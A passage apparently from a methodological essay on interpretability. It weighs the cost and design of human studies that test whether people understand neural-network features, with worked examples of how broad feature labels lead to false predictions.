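The fuller test would take more work but need not cost much more. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues at $12,000, or about 9 cents for each of its 130,000 answers. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each, also about 9 cents per answer, before any fees. At that rate, 20 people could each make 40 predictions about each of 100 features for roughly $7,000. Preparing the near misses and edits would probably cost more than collecting the answers, and people might take longer to answer harder questions.

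Simple tests can cover many more features for the same money. The 2023 study spent roughly $16 on each of its more than 700 units, while the 2026 study spent about 22 cents on each of almost 6,000 features. Colin and colleagues found in their pilot that researchers comparing whole models are better off collecting a few answers about each of many features. But one or two answers per feature are too few to show which features people understand.

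Colin and colleagues also note that their two tasks, pointing and describing, ranked the six models similarly, and suggest that either one may be enough in future. The similar rankings are a reasonable argument for comparing models with whichever task is easier to run. They are weaker evidence that the tasks measure comprehension, because both groups saw the same kind of page and neither task included near misses. If people tend to form ideas that are too broad, both tasks could fail to detect this for every model and still rank the models similarly.

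Some researchers may reasonably want to measure less than comprehension. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell active examples from inactive ones, whether or not they can put the pattern into words. The odd-one-out test suits this definition and doesn't penalise features that have no convenient name. It still leaves open which inactive examples the person should be able to reject.

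Partial understanding is also enough for some uses. Someone looking for features related to animals can safely label the golden retriever feature "dogs" and examine it more closely later. The same label would be a poor guide to when the feature is active. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs has 10 golden retrievers, 90 other dogs and 900 photographs without dogs, and the person wrongly predicts activation for 10% of the photographs without dogs. The person will predict activation for 9 of the retrievers, 54 of the other dogs and 90 of the remaining photographs, so only 9 of the 153 predictions will be right.

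Other uses depend more on the cases a person would wrongly expect to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which one might hope is active on all of them. If it is active on only some kinds, a person who studies it will learn how the model handles those kinds and may wrongly assume that it handles the rest the same way. A test for this purpose should include many harmful requests that don't activate the feature, even if the person can already tell harmful requests from recipes.
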